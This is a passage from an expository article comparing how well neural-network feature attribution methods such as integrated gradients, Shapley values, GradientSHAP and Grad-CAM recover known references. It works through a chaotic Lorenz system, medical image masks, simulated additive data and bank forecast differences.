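Averaged over sentences, the three attribution methods for the small network agreed more with each other than with the interventions. The correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. As Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude, agreement among methods is not evidence that they have found the features that matter.

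### A physical system with known equations

When a network imitates a system with known equations, researchers can calculate what its explanations would be if it had learned the system perfectly. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, did this for Lorenz-63, a simple chaotic system that meteorologists use to study predictability:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac83z.$$

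The state $(x,y,z)$ circles around one of two lobes, then crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a small change in $x$ or $y$ can determine which lobe the state circles next. Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its predictions explained 99.99 percent of the variance in test data.

They used the equations to calculate the exact derivatives of the true forecast. Substituting these derivatives for the network's gradients in the integrated gradients formula gave a physical reference for that method. They built similar references for the plain gradient and for gradient times input.

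Each kind of method came closest to its own reference. For gradient times input, LRP, integrated gradients and Shapley values, the correlation in magnitude was 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference (excluding one LRP variant) and 0.19 to 0.33 with the other kind's reference. A low correlation with the other kind's reference means that the method measures a different quantity, and is not evidence of a bad estimate.

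Higgs and colleagues compared exact Shapley values with integrated gradients, using the mean state as the baseline for both. The two methods gave similar explanations, so approximating Shapley values with integrated gradients probably introduced little error here. The researchers did not test DeepSHAP or expected gradients. With three inputs, computing exact Shapley values takes only eight network evaluations, while integrated gradients usually takes more than eight gradient evaluations.

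The comparison is slightly unfair to the Shapley values because it measures them against integrated gradients for the true system, which can differ from that system's Shapley values even when the network models the system perfectly. Running the Lorenz equations from the eight combinations of baseline and input values would give the right reference.

Higgs and colleagues isolated the effect of the baseline by changing it while keeping the network and method the same. With the mean state as the baseline, integrated gradients treated the two lobes about equally. With a state at the far left of one lobe, attributions were near zero around that state and grew towards the other lobe. When they drew the Shapley background from states close to the one being explained, the map resembled the plain gradient.

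Mamalakis and colleagues published a similar result from a climate model in 2023. A network estimated the global mean temperature for 2022 from a map of temperatures. With a baseline of zero degrees, most of the attribution went to the tropics and subtropics, but when the baseline was the average for 1850 to 1880, the attribution went to land and mid-latitude oceans. Both attributions can be correct, because the first explains why the Earth isn't at zero degrees and the second explains why it has warmed.

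Surprisingly, explanations were furthest from their physical references in the stable lobes, where the network's forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues conclude that accurate forecasts don't prove that a network has learned the right dynamics, since many wrong sensitivities can still produce a good forecast where errors grow slowly. The measure may contribute to this pattern because it compares the directions of two sets of numbers. The true derivatives are larger near the crossing, so an error of the same absolute size changes the direction less there.

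Exact Shapley values have no estimation error, so it can't explain any of this mismatch. If a network has learned the wrong dynamics, a correct explanation of it should disagree with the physics. The test is useful for auditing the network, but a low score isn't evidence against the explanation.

### Labelled regions in images

For images, researchers often compare the estimates with a mask that an expert has drawn around the relevant object or disease. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 image classifiers with 7 million to 303 million parameters. The images were chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays showing a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

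For a mask of $K$ pixels, the main measure is the fraction of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask. The baseline is a random ranking, which would score, on average, the fraction of the image that the mask covers. The table shows the range over the 11 models. GradientSHAP is expected gradients with added noise. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from the gradients at a late layer. Permutation swaps patches between images and measures the effect on performance.

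| Method | COVID-19 | Pets | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking (average mask share) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Plain gradient | 0.25–0.30 | 0.32–0.37 | 0.014–0.033 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.20–0.23 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.016–0.031 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20–0.24 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.018–0.032 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.20–0.35 | 0.31–0.46 | 0.009–0.024 |
| Permutation | 0.26–0.38 | 0.29–0.37 | 0.009–0.022 |

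On the COVID-19 images, the plain gradient, which needs only one backward pass, beat GradientSHAP for all 11 models. GradientSHAP was only slightly better than a random ranking. On the pneumothorax images, its best score was about twice the random level. Its scores there look much worse than on the COVID-19 images because the masks cover only 1.4 percent of the image.

Larger models didn't reliably do better. Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 comparisons between model sizes. The largest model did significantly better in 11, a smaller model matched or beat it in 31, and there was no significant difference in the other 48. Most of the differences were small.

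The comparison includes no exact or sampled Shapley values, so it can't show whether GradientSHAP estimated them badly. The baseline could also affect the results a great deal. Trapped air looks dark on an X-ray, so with a black baseline those pixels would get little credit even if the network relied on them.

A mask also marks where the disease is, which may not be the part of the image the network uses. If a classifier relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, a perfect attribution would score zero. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the low pneumothorax scores may mean the models use cues outside the masks. That is plausible, but it assumes the attributions are correct, which the masks were supposed to test.

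Calculating exact Shapley values could help here, since treating the masked region as one player and the rest of the image as another leaves only four coalitions for each baseline. If the masked region's Shapley value is close to zero, the network probably does rely on something else. If the value is large but GradientSHAP assigns the region almost no attribution, the error more likely lies in the attribution method.

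### Simulated data with known effects

Simulated data remove the doubt about what drives the outcome. In 2024, Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated outcomes by adding separate effects of independent features:

$$Y=\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i\,g(X_i)+\varepsilon.$$

They trained networks on 12 such features and repeated this 200 times for each setting. For every feature, they calculated the correlation across 1,000 test cases between its true effect, $\beta_i g(x_i)$, and its attribution.

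This measure largely prevents the choice of baseline from lowering scores. In an additive model, changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's attributions by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Trained networks are only approximately additive, so the baseline still had some effect. Methods with a zero baseline did worse on nonlinear effects when the data weren't centred on zero, and using the feature means instead corrected this.

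DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and expected gradients all followed the true effects closely, especially the strong ones. DeepSHAP with RevealCancel did particularly well. It was more accurate than SHAP's model-agnostic sampling method, but that method used only 50 samples, so noise may explain the difference. Koenen and Wright conclude that the faster methods accurately approximate Shapley values, but showing this would require a more precise reference. They could have calculated the exact values, since there were only 12 features.

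The simulation is also an easy case for these methods, because integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on additive functions. The results therefore can't show the errors that interactions cause, as Koenen and Wright acknowledge.

Plain gradients had correlations of around zero with the effects of continuous features, but they were among the best methods in a second test. For this test, Koenen and Wright simulated 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and used each method's largest absolute scores for each test case to pick out those ten. Plain gradients were almost perfect for linear effects and categorical features. DeepSHAP with RevealCancel was the most reliable of the other methods, and it beat plain gradients on nonlinear effects when there was plenty of training data.

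The two tests measure different things. If an important feature equals its average in a given case, its contribution relative to that average is zero, so a good attribution method ranks it low for that case, even though its gradient is still large. The gradient is therefore better for deciding whether the model uses the feature at all, but worse for measuring how much the feature contributed to one prediction.

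Koenen and Wright argue that different baselines cause most of the disagreement among attribution methods. Their simulations support this claim when the model is additive. In models with strong interactions, methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline.

### One change in inputs, several correct answers

Banks face a version of this problem when they update their forecasts of loan losses. The loans, the economic scenario and the models may all change between two runs, and managers want to know how much each contributed to the change in the forecast. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) compares methods for dividing up that change. The comparison is mathematical, with no experimental results, but it shows that several methods can give different answers even when none of them makes an estimation error.

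To illustrate the differences, suppose the forecast is $F=uvw^2$, and all three inputs rise from 0 in the first run to 1 in the second. The forecast also rises from 0 to 1.

| Method | $u$ | $v$ | $w$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching $u$, then $v$, then $w$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact Shapley value | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 |
| Owen value, with $v$ and $w$ grouped | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
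| Expected gradients, with a second baseline $(\tfrac12,1,1)$ | ⅜ | ⅛ | ¼ | ¾ |

Banks often use the method in the first row, and its result depends on the chosen order. The Owen value averages only over orders that keep the members of a group together, which makes sense if $v$ and $w$ are part of the same economic scenario. Sampling random orders, or fitting Kernel SHAP to enough coalitions, would approach the exact Shapley values.

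Expected gradients, which Mei and Lin call Gradient SHAP, gives a total of ¾ because it averages over two baselines whose forecasts are 0 and ½. It correctly explains the change from the average of those forecasts, ¼, but the managers asked about the change from the first run. More draws wouldn't fix this, but using the first run as the only baseline would, in which case the method estimates integrated gradients.

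Gradients can also miss a change completely. Risk models often sort inputs such as balances into bands, so the forecast jumps at the edge of a band and stays flat within it. Suppose the example replaced $w$ with $\mathrm{band}(w)$, which is 0 below ½ and 1 above it, giving $F=uv\cdot\mathrm{band}(w)$. The exact Shapley values would still be ⅓ each. Integrated gradients would give ⅜ to $u$, ⅜ to $v$ and nothing to $w$, because the gradient for $w$ is zero everywhere except at the jump. In this case the error is detectable, because the attributions sum to ¾ instead of 1.

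Coalition methods also have a practical limit, because a new model may not accept the previous year's data format. Mei and Lin recommend treating inputs that can't be changed separately as one player, which also reduces the computation. With five blocks of inputs and the two original runs already available, exact Shapley values need only 30 more runs of the forecasting system, so a bank may not need an approximation.
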